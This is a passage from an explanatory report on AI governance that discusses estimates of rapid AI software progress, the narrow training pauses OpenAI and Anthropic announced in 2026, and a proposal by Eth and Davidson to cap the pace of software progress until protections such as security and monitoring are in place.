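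The 30-fold figure could be too low because the example ignores duplicated work among researchers. In Forethought's median case, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%. If r is still 0.7, the difficulty of finding new ideas must also rise more slowly than the example assumes. Each doubling then takes only 9% longer than the last, instead of 35%, and software improves about 250-fold in eleven months. The 30-fold figure could also be too high, if the first doubling took several months or if a shortage of experiments soon reduced r.

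The training pauses of 2026 were much narrower than a hardware freeze. According to its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause in August on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) intended for deployed models, and held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI extended the pause to other training of its most capable models, and to evaluating them or running them with tools. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

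These decisions stopped particular runs and uses of models, but none limited buying or installing chips. At the rate OpenAI's compute grew in 2025, computing power would grow by about 5% during a two-week pause and double during a six-month pause. A company that paused training but kept buying chips could therefore resume with larger runs than before.

Eth and Davidson suggest that companies limit the pace of software progress directly. A company could commit not to develop AI that would speed up the field's progress beyond a threshold, such as five times the recent pace, until it had specific protections. These could include strong security against theft, monitoring for misaligned AI, and outside approval for the most important decisions. The commitment would apply whether or not new chips were arriving. To enforce it, outsiders would need to measure software progress inside companies, which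 is much harder to observe than a data centre.
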